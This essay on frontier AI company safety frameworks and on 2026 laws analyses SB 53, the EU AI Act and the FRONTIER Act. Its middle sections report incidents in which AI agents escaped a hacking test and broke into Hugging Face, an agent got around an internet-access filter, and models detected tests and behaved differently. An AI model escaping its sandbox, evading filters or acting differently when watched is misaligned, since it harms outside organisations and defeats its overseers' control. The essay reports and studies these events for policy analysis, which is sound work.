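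These scores shouldn't be compared with those of Wang and colleagues, who checked whether companies had published evidence of specific actions. SaferAI compared companies' written policies with the standards of much older industries, so OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% do not mean that its conduct got worse. SaferAI did not check whether companies follow their frameworks, but it mentions one company, xAI, that did not. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits.

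Assessments from 2026 are also critical. The Future of Life Institute's summer index found that the frameworks have "weak teeth". In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared the companies' voluntary commitments with five other ways of governing AI, including American medical device regulation and the EU's AI Act, and rated the voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, and Rost offers the patterns only as hypotheses. He also notes that recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that this has become more common. So a company could run every test it promised and still miss the ability it was looking for.

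### What happened to the promises under competition

Companies can also weaken their frameworks over time. While SaferAI was working on its assessment, xAI and Google DeepMind issued new versions of theirs. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" throughout. Its draft had included specific capability thresholds, which it removed a month after releasing Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded them. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research progressing at, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, and changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes. It acknowledges that some may reflect lessons learned, or changes in what the companies disclose rather than in what they do, but outsiders can't tell which.

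OpenAI did explain its April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. The new version said OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

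OpenAI presents this clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives broader reasons for the revision: stronger models need more planning, frequent releases need tests that can keep up, more companies now build frontier models, and OpenAI had learned from experience. It doesn't mention OpenAI losing customers because of its caution. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both the clause and OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. The revision did add one requirement, a report on the safeguards for each model that needs them.

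The clause makes sense for a single company. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, holding back a similar model prevents little harm and loses customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when competitors use weaker safeguards. But if every company reasons this way, each one that follows the first unguarded release can truthfully say that its own model added only a little risk. SaferAI found similar provisions at other companies, so one careless company could lead several careful ones to loosen their standards. Google DeepMind's latest framework lets it justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors, and Meta's thresholds apply only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

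Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause training. The first version had committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as PC Gamer quotes it, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. By 2025, the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had similar capabilities without equivalent protection.

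Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's position matches that of company A in the two-company game, which declines to earn 1 while B earns 5.

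Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside reviews, and Anthropic (2026) says the changes are meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. But risk reports disclose the company's decisions without limiting them as the pledge did. Anthropic had also issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May, so anyone who wants to hold the company to it first has to check which version is in force.

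In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but credits it for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking them later. SaferAI similarly contrasts Anthropic with xAI and Google DeepMind, because Anthropic published its reasons at length. Those reasons help outsiders judge the decision, but publishing them doesn't restore the protection. The episode is probably the best evidence that companies under competition won't keep a burdensome promise if nothing else holds them to it, since even Anthropic, which scored highest for its framework and had done the most to promote such policies, gave its promise up.

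### The pauses of 2026

There is also evidence that if-then promises work, at least when keeping them is not too burdensome. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, as the frameworks say they should, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Extra safeguards are less of a burden than a pause, because the company can still release its model.

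The pauses came after a series of accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

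Both companies then stopped some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

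A larger pause followed in September. On the 20th, an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. This account comes from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer. Days later, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

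The accidents are the simplest explanation for the pauses. Within weeks of an accident, each company paused the kind of work that had gone wrong. Anthropic's tests had reached real organisations, so it halted outside hacking tests. OpenAI's agent had misused its internet access, so OpenAI paused work that gave models access to tools. A company could do this purely to protect itself, since another break-in would bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

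OpenAI's voluntary commitments may have contributed to its decision to pause some work on an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. Its framework says that if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is close to what the framework requires, but it happened less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, which would have been reason enough for stricter controls.

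On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The framework permits this if the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are, so the company may have kept its promise or may have interpreted it generously.

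Anthropic's pause is harder to credit to a promise, because six months earlier the company had dropped its pledge to pause. A defender of voluntary frameworks could argue that years of working under one had given Anthropic the staff and procedures to recognise a problem and stop, which is plausible but hard to test.

Outside pressure is the hardest factor to separate from the others. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack quiet, because Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI had identified its own agents. A Senate inquiry into the breach, which Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), began too late to explain the August pauses but could have influenced those in September. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that federal investigators were already examining the industry when OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

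The companies' frameworks were not purely voluntary by then either, because California had required large developers to publish and follow one since January. OpenAI has two frameworks: the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what the law requires, and the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It is therefore unclear whether breaking the promise to halt at the Critical level would also break the law. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much that possibility worried its managers in August.

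Most of the pauses were short, and they show little about what a company would do if caution meant losing a year's lead. The shelved release is more impressive, because withholding a planned product gives rivals time to win customers. But businesses may not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have held GPT-6.1 Astra back for commercial reasons alone. A harder case would be a model that customers want, that has caused no accident, and that fails a safety test while a rival is about to release something similar. Without access to companies' internal test results, outsiders can't know whether a company has already faced this situation and released the model anyway.

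## What do the new laws take over from company practice?

A law can make some of those test results public. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish, with each new model, a summary of how they assessed it for catastrophic risk and what they found. This requirement builds on existing company practice. In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature notes that the major developers had "already voluntarily" made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough.

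California's SB 53 turns some of the promises companies made in 2023 and 2024 into legal requirements and leaves others voluntary. A company must now publish reports on its models and describe how it tests them for dangerous abilities and protects unreleased weights. The promise to share information about risks has become a duty to report certain incidents to the state. Paying outsiders who find flaws remains voluntary, as does research on bias or climate change. The Seoul pledge to hold back a model whose risks are intolerable also remains voluntary, because SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews risks before a release but not to cancel the release.

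The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. "Code" marks commitments in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Not law |
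| **Safety framework** | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Adopt, follow and send to regulator (Code) | Publish and follow; regulator sets minimum content |
| **Risk report on a new model** | Public, by release | Public, by release | To regulator, by release (Code) | Public, by release |
| **Incident report** | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code) | Within 72 hours |
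| **Whistleblowers** | Protects safety staff | No protection of its own | General EU whistleblower law | No protection of its own |
| **Outside checks** | Disclose any use | Disclose any use | Outside evaluation, with exceptions (Code) | Yearly audit; the largest developers also need a licensed assessor |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's start date. For a company that already complies in California, the main change will be a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

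SB 315, the Illinois bill that requires outside evaluation, passed shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

### One model release under SB 53

Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue last year and has a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ operations to make the model better at long tasks. SB 53 counts both amounts, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, just above the law's threshold of 10²⁶. Because the company's revenue is above $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and must meet the full set of duties. A developer with a similar model but revenue below that level would mainly have to provide a short factual report on each release and report serious incidents.

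The company must already have a framework for its frontier models on its website. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets and tests capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies based on the results, how it secures its weights and how it uses outside assessors. The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without human supervision, or a loss of control over the model.

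Suppose the tests show that the model crosses the company's threshold for biological weapons. Under the framework, such a model needs a filter to block dangerous requests, but the filter isn't ready. The company can delay the release or change the framework. SB 53 allows changes and gives the company 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The company could apparently rewrite the rule on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish both by 31 March. California's attorney general might argue that the company broke the framework that was on its website at the time of release, and the statute doesn't clearly settle who would be right.

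Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training about two months after SB 53 took effect. Even if the pledge had been part of the framework Anthropic keeps for California, the law would only have required the company to publish the change and its reasons. Companies can therefore abandon a promise openly as easily as before, but the law makes it harder to do so quietly, as xAI did when it removed its capability thresholds.

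By release day the company must publish a transparency report. The report lists the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and gives a way to contact the company. It also summarises the risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card, which many companies already publish, is enough if it contains all of this. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must say what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Giving the model to outside testers doesn't count as a release, so a company can have outsiders look for problems before it has to publish the report.

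Some duties don't depend on a release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. Officials can therefore learn about a dangerous model that the company never releases. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public probably can't learn about it.

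The company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under AGORA's copy of the statute, stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

California's law might not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. The remaining category of reportable incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about how almost every part of that definition applies.

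Employees are another source of information. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The ban covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and update the person who used it every month.

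### Having a framework and having a good one

Under one hypothetical framework, a company will test each model with 50 novices and hold the model back if their plans for making a known pathogen are significantly better than those of 50 novices without it. Under another, the company will consider biological risks and apply whatever mitigations it finds appropriate.

California can enforce the first company's framework if the company tests only ten people or releases a model that fails. The second company has promised so little that it could hardly violate its framework. The attorney general could still object that this framework doesn't define thresholds, which SB 53 requires frameworks to address. But a threshold defined as "a substantial increase in risk" might satisfy that requirement, and the statute doesn't let an official reject a framework because its thresholds are too high or its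 safeguards too weak.

SB 53 requires the companies it covers to have a framework and follow it, but it doesn't require the framework to be good. The more exact a company's promise, the easier it is for the state to prove a violation, which gives in-house lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will".

The law does push a little in the other direction. A company must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, so a framework much weaker than its rivals' will at least be noticeable. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claims to test rigorously but does very little therefore faces more legal risk than one that promises very little. This rule protects readers from being lied to, but it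 doesn't by itself make any model safer.

A law that requires good frameworks needs a standard for judging them, but a standard written into law may soon be out of date. The European Union tries to avoid this by putting a broad duty in the law and the details in a code that companies can choose to sign.

### How a voluntary code works inside a binding law

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than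 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Article 55 is short, and "mitigate" is open to many readings. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how a company can comply with the article. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. In its safety chapter, signatories commit to adopt a framework, identify and analyse risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and proceed with a model only if they are. Before putting a model on the market, they send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Code also asks for independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

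Signing the Code is voluntary. Until formal European standards replace it, a company that signs can point to the Code when the Commission asks how it meets Article 55. The Commission then knows where to look, but it can still find that the company failed to do what it said. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them.

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still had to comply with the act, though not with the Code's particular procedures, whereas a company that declined to sign the Seoul commitments had no obligations under them.

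The Code takes over more of the Seoul pledge than SB 53 does, because a signatory commits not to proceed when it finds the risk unacceptable. But the company proposes its own criteria for "acceptable", and the AI Office is the first to see its reasoning. The quality of European frameworks will therefore depend on whether officials are willing to tell a company that its criteria are bad. Officials gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

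### What happened to audits in California

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains in its analysis that the bill's author removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. The state's Department of Technology now recommends new definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

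Without an audit, outsiders mostly depend on the company's own summary to learn whether it followed its framework. Legislators considered outside checks in separate bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. An early 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers would have applied voluntarily, and certification would have given them some protection in lawsuits. The version of AB 1405 debated that year would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

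Certification gives a company a reason to agree to an audit, and enrolment gives the public some reason to trust the auditor. A mandatory audit law needs something like both, because a company that must hire an auditor but can choose any it likes has a reason to choose a lenient one.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

On 23 July 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a federal bill with both kinds of check, on the company and on its auditor. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of SB 53's language and then adds to it. It sorts developers into three groups:

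- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a framework, follow it, register with the government and hire an auditor every year.
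- A very large frontier developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed assessor.

Each year, an auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the company publishes a redacted report within 30 days. The audit would fix the main weakness in SB 53's duty to follow a framework, which is that nobody outside the company routinely checks compliance.

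The licensed assessor would have the harder task of judging whether the framework is any good. The bill calls this assessor an independent verification organisation, and an official at the Department of Commerce would license it only if it is independent of the AI industry. It would report at least every six months and could recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to say what it will do about them, and a week later the assessor would give an opinion on whether its response is enough. The bill leaves the question of when a correction becomes compulsory to later regulations.

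An assessor also needs to know what "good enough" means. The bill requires a company to reduce risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. For example, a hypothetical model with $20 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. At a 3% chance, the expected damage would be $30 billion and the model would fail.

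That is at least a standard, whereas SaferAI found no company that would say what probability of severe harm it accepts. But nobody can measure a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster with any confidence, and the company will know far more than the assessor about the benefits. The test also permits more danger from more useful models. People who would never accept a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from a private company, however good its product, will think the standard is wrong even if an assessor applies it perfectly.

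The government must revoke the assessor's licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the assessor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Victims could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. That protection might persuade competent organisations to take on work that could otherwise bankrupt them, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as nearly their only incentive to be honest.

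The FRONTIER Act drops some of California's conditions for reporting incidents. Theft of weights and loss of control count whether or not anyone is hurt, and the company has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has happened. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted, although OpenAI announced its role faster than the bill would have required. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a rival bill, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act and two days after OpenAI's announcement. Lieu's bill might not have covered the attack, because it applies to incidents outside structured testing in systems offered to others, and the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model.

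Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, as Anthropic thinks they may, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### Stopping a model

The bill's emergency power has no counterpart in SB 53. The secretary of commerce can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it says otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

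Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem before receiving an order, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires by 15 April unless a final order replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after a new finding based on the facts at that time.

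Until a final order is issued, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days to an order based on a mistake. That is a serious loss for a product that competitors may overtake within months, and it explains why the bill makes the power subject to written reasons, deadlines and notices to Congress. Supporters can answer that a court case might easily last longer than the emergency.

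The section would also make this power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block any attempt to bypass the procedure. Companies that worry about arbitrary government action might find this clause attractive, even though the section as a whole gives the government more power over them.

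### The June draft is a different bill

Several accounts confuse the FRONTIER Act with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), for example, dates the FRONTIER Act to June. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft, but the two differ in ways that matter to states and companies.

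The 269-page draft covered much besides frontier safety. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post comparing the draft with the later FRONTIER Act, describes the Act as the core of the draft without its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft put its main duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that the draft required all of these developers to hire a licensed assessor. The FRONTIER Act requires this only of the very largest.

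The draft also had a section against retaliation towards AI whistleblowers, listed in the table of contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such section, so employees in states without their own whistleblower protections would gain little from it. California's protection for safety staff would probably survive, because whistleblowing isn't among the subjects on which the bill restricts the states.

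The most disputed difference is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper agreed in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could displace all three. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the block, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

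### From a ceiling to a floor

The FRONTIER Act replaced the three-year freeze with a narrower ban that has no end date. Under section 9(b), states could not adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how others use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply laws that don't single out AI developers.

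The word "new" leaves some doubt about laws already in force, but the ban on enforcing such rules suggests that much of SB 53 would become unenforceable. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, it also asked Congress to keep state laws until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives companies at least a year to publish their federal frameworks but sets no later date for overriding state laws, so Congress could end California's duty to publish a framework a year before the federal duty begins.

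On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that reverses the approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would use "floor preemption", in which federal law displaces weaker state rules and leaves more protective ones alone. By the end of November she had not released the full text. It will have to specify who decides whether a state law is more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises.

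SB 53 is hard to compare with the federal bill because it is weaker on one point and stronger on another. It gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while the federal bill gives them 72 hours. But it requires a company's framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, which is missing from the list of required subjects in the July text of the federal bill. If a court compares the laws provision by provision, California keeps the second rule and loses the first. Companies would then have to follow a mixture of federal and state rules, which industry groups wanted a federal law to prevent. If the court compares the laws as a whole, somebody has to decide whether the missing subject matters more than 12 days' delay.

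Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that he has not yet signed on to the changes, which would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The elections on 3 November strengthened her position, as Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lieu, who will become the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, has said that he would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own testing and audit bill with a floor.

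None of this has changed the law yet. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House sent the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees on the day it was introduced. The House has not passed it. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

President Trump can also veto whatever the new Congress passes. An override takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill there that would require safety plans and incident reports much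 like California's. Trump is therefore unlikely to welcome a federal law that lets states go further.

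## Do these laws change what it pays a company to do?

The FRONTIER Act is still in committee, so the main laws in force for frontier developers are California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Such laws could give companies a financial reason to be careful by imposing fines, giving customers and investors information they can compare, and producing evidence for courts and insurers. They could also protect employees who report problems and make rivals bear similar costs. Each route depends on several steps, and the first year of SB 53 has shown where some of them fail.

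### How much a fine matters

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, depending on its severity. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer can be penalized if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework.

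In May 2026 Anthropic put its annualised revenue at about $47 billion. At that rate it takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, about every 11 minutes. The EU's maximum for failings such as inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Three percent of $47 billion is about $1.4 billion, or 1,400 times California's maximum. The actual EU ceiling for Anthropic would probably be lower, because turnover is what a company sold in a past year, while annualised revenue projects a recent month or quarter over a whole year. The two can differ widely for a company growing this fast.

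Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company with $47 billion in annual revenue can skip a safety test and release a model one week earlier, and the new model raises sales by 5%. A week's revenue is about $900 million, so releasing early adds $45 million in sales. If a tenth of that is profit, the company gains $4.5 million. The table shows how likely a single maximum fine would have to be to cancel that gain.

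| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance needed to cancel a gain of $4.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Not enough even if certain |
| SB 53 before amendment | $10 million | 45% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | $50 million, if the computation for training cost $500 million | 9% |
| EU AI Act | About $1.4 billion | 0.3% |

The $10 million figure comes from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which lists the cut to $1 million among the amendments that narrowed the bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of the computation, at up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. That formula has the advantage of setting larger fines for larger models.

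Whether fines would outweigh the gain depends largely on how a court counts violations. A company that skipped a promised test and then published a false report about it might have committed two violations, and five maximum fines would outweigh the gain in this example. The figure for the gain is also hypothetical, and a company in a close race might value a week much more highly.

But some duties in SB 53 cost far less than $4.5 million to obey. A company that already writes system cards spends very little extra to publish one that meets the law, so even a modest fine gives it a reason to comply. SB 53's fines are probably large enough to make companies publish documents, but they are too small to make a company delay a valuable release.

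### What enforcers have done so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached this risk level and OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that high cyber risk alone does not trigger the safeguards. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. As a private group, the Midas Project cannot itself sue under SB 53.

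California said the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although the attack looked like a much clearer case for a frontier AI law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, says Governor Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047 and sign the narrower SB 53.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the attack anyway. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he subpoenaed the company around the start of October as part of a wider inquiry into incidents with its models. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws,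 not SB 53. But the unfair competition law covers unlawful practices as well as misleading ones, so a breach of another statute could support the case.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, did not follow its own internal policies, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these cases are self-reported and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

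OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court had ruled on the competing claims when the suit became public.

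Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. With two named defendants, he would have to prove 200 violations to reach $1 million. But if a court counted each of a million misled customers as a separate violation, the total would be $5 billion. He also wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order that slowed OpenAI's training could cost it more than any fine SB 53 allows.

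Other states have put pressure on OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that several attorneys general have jointly demanded more information about the attack. The demand is not a lawsuit or a finding.

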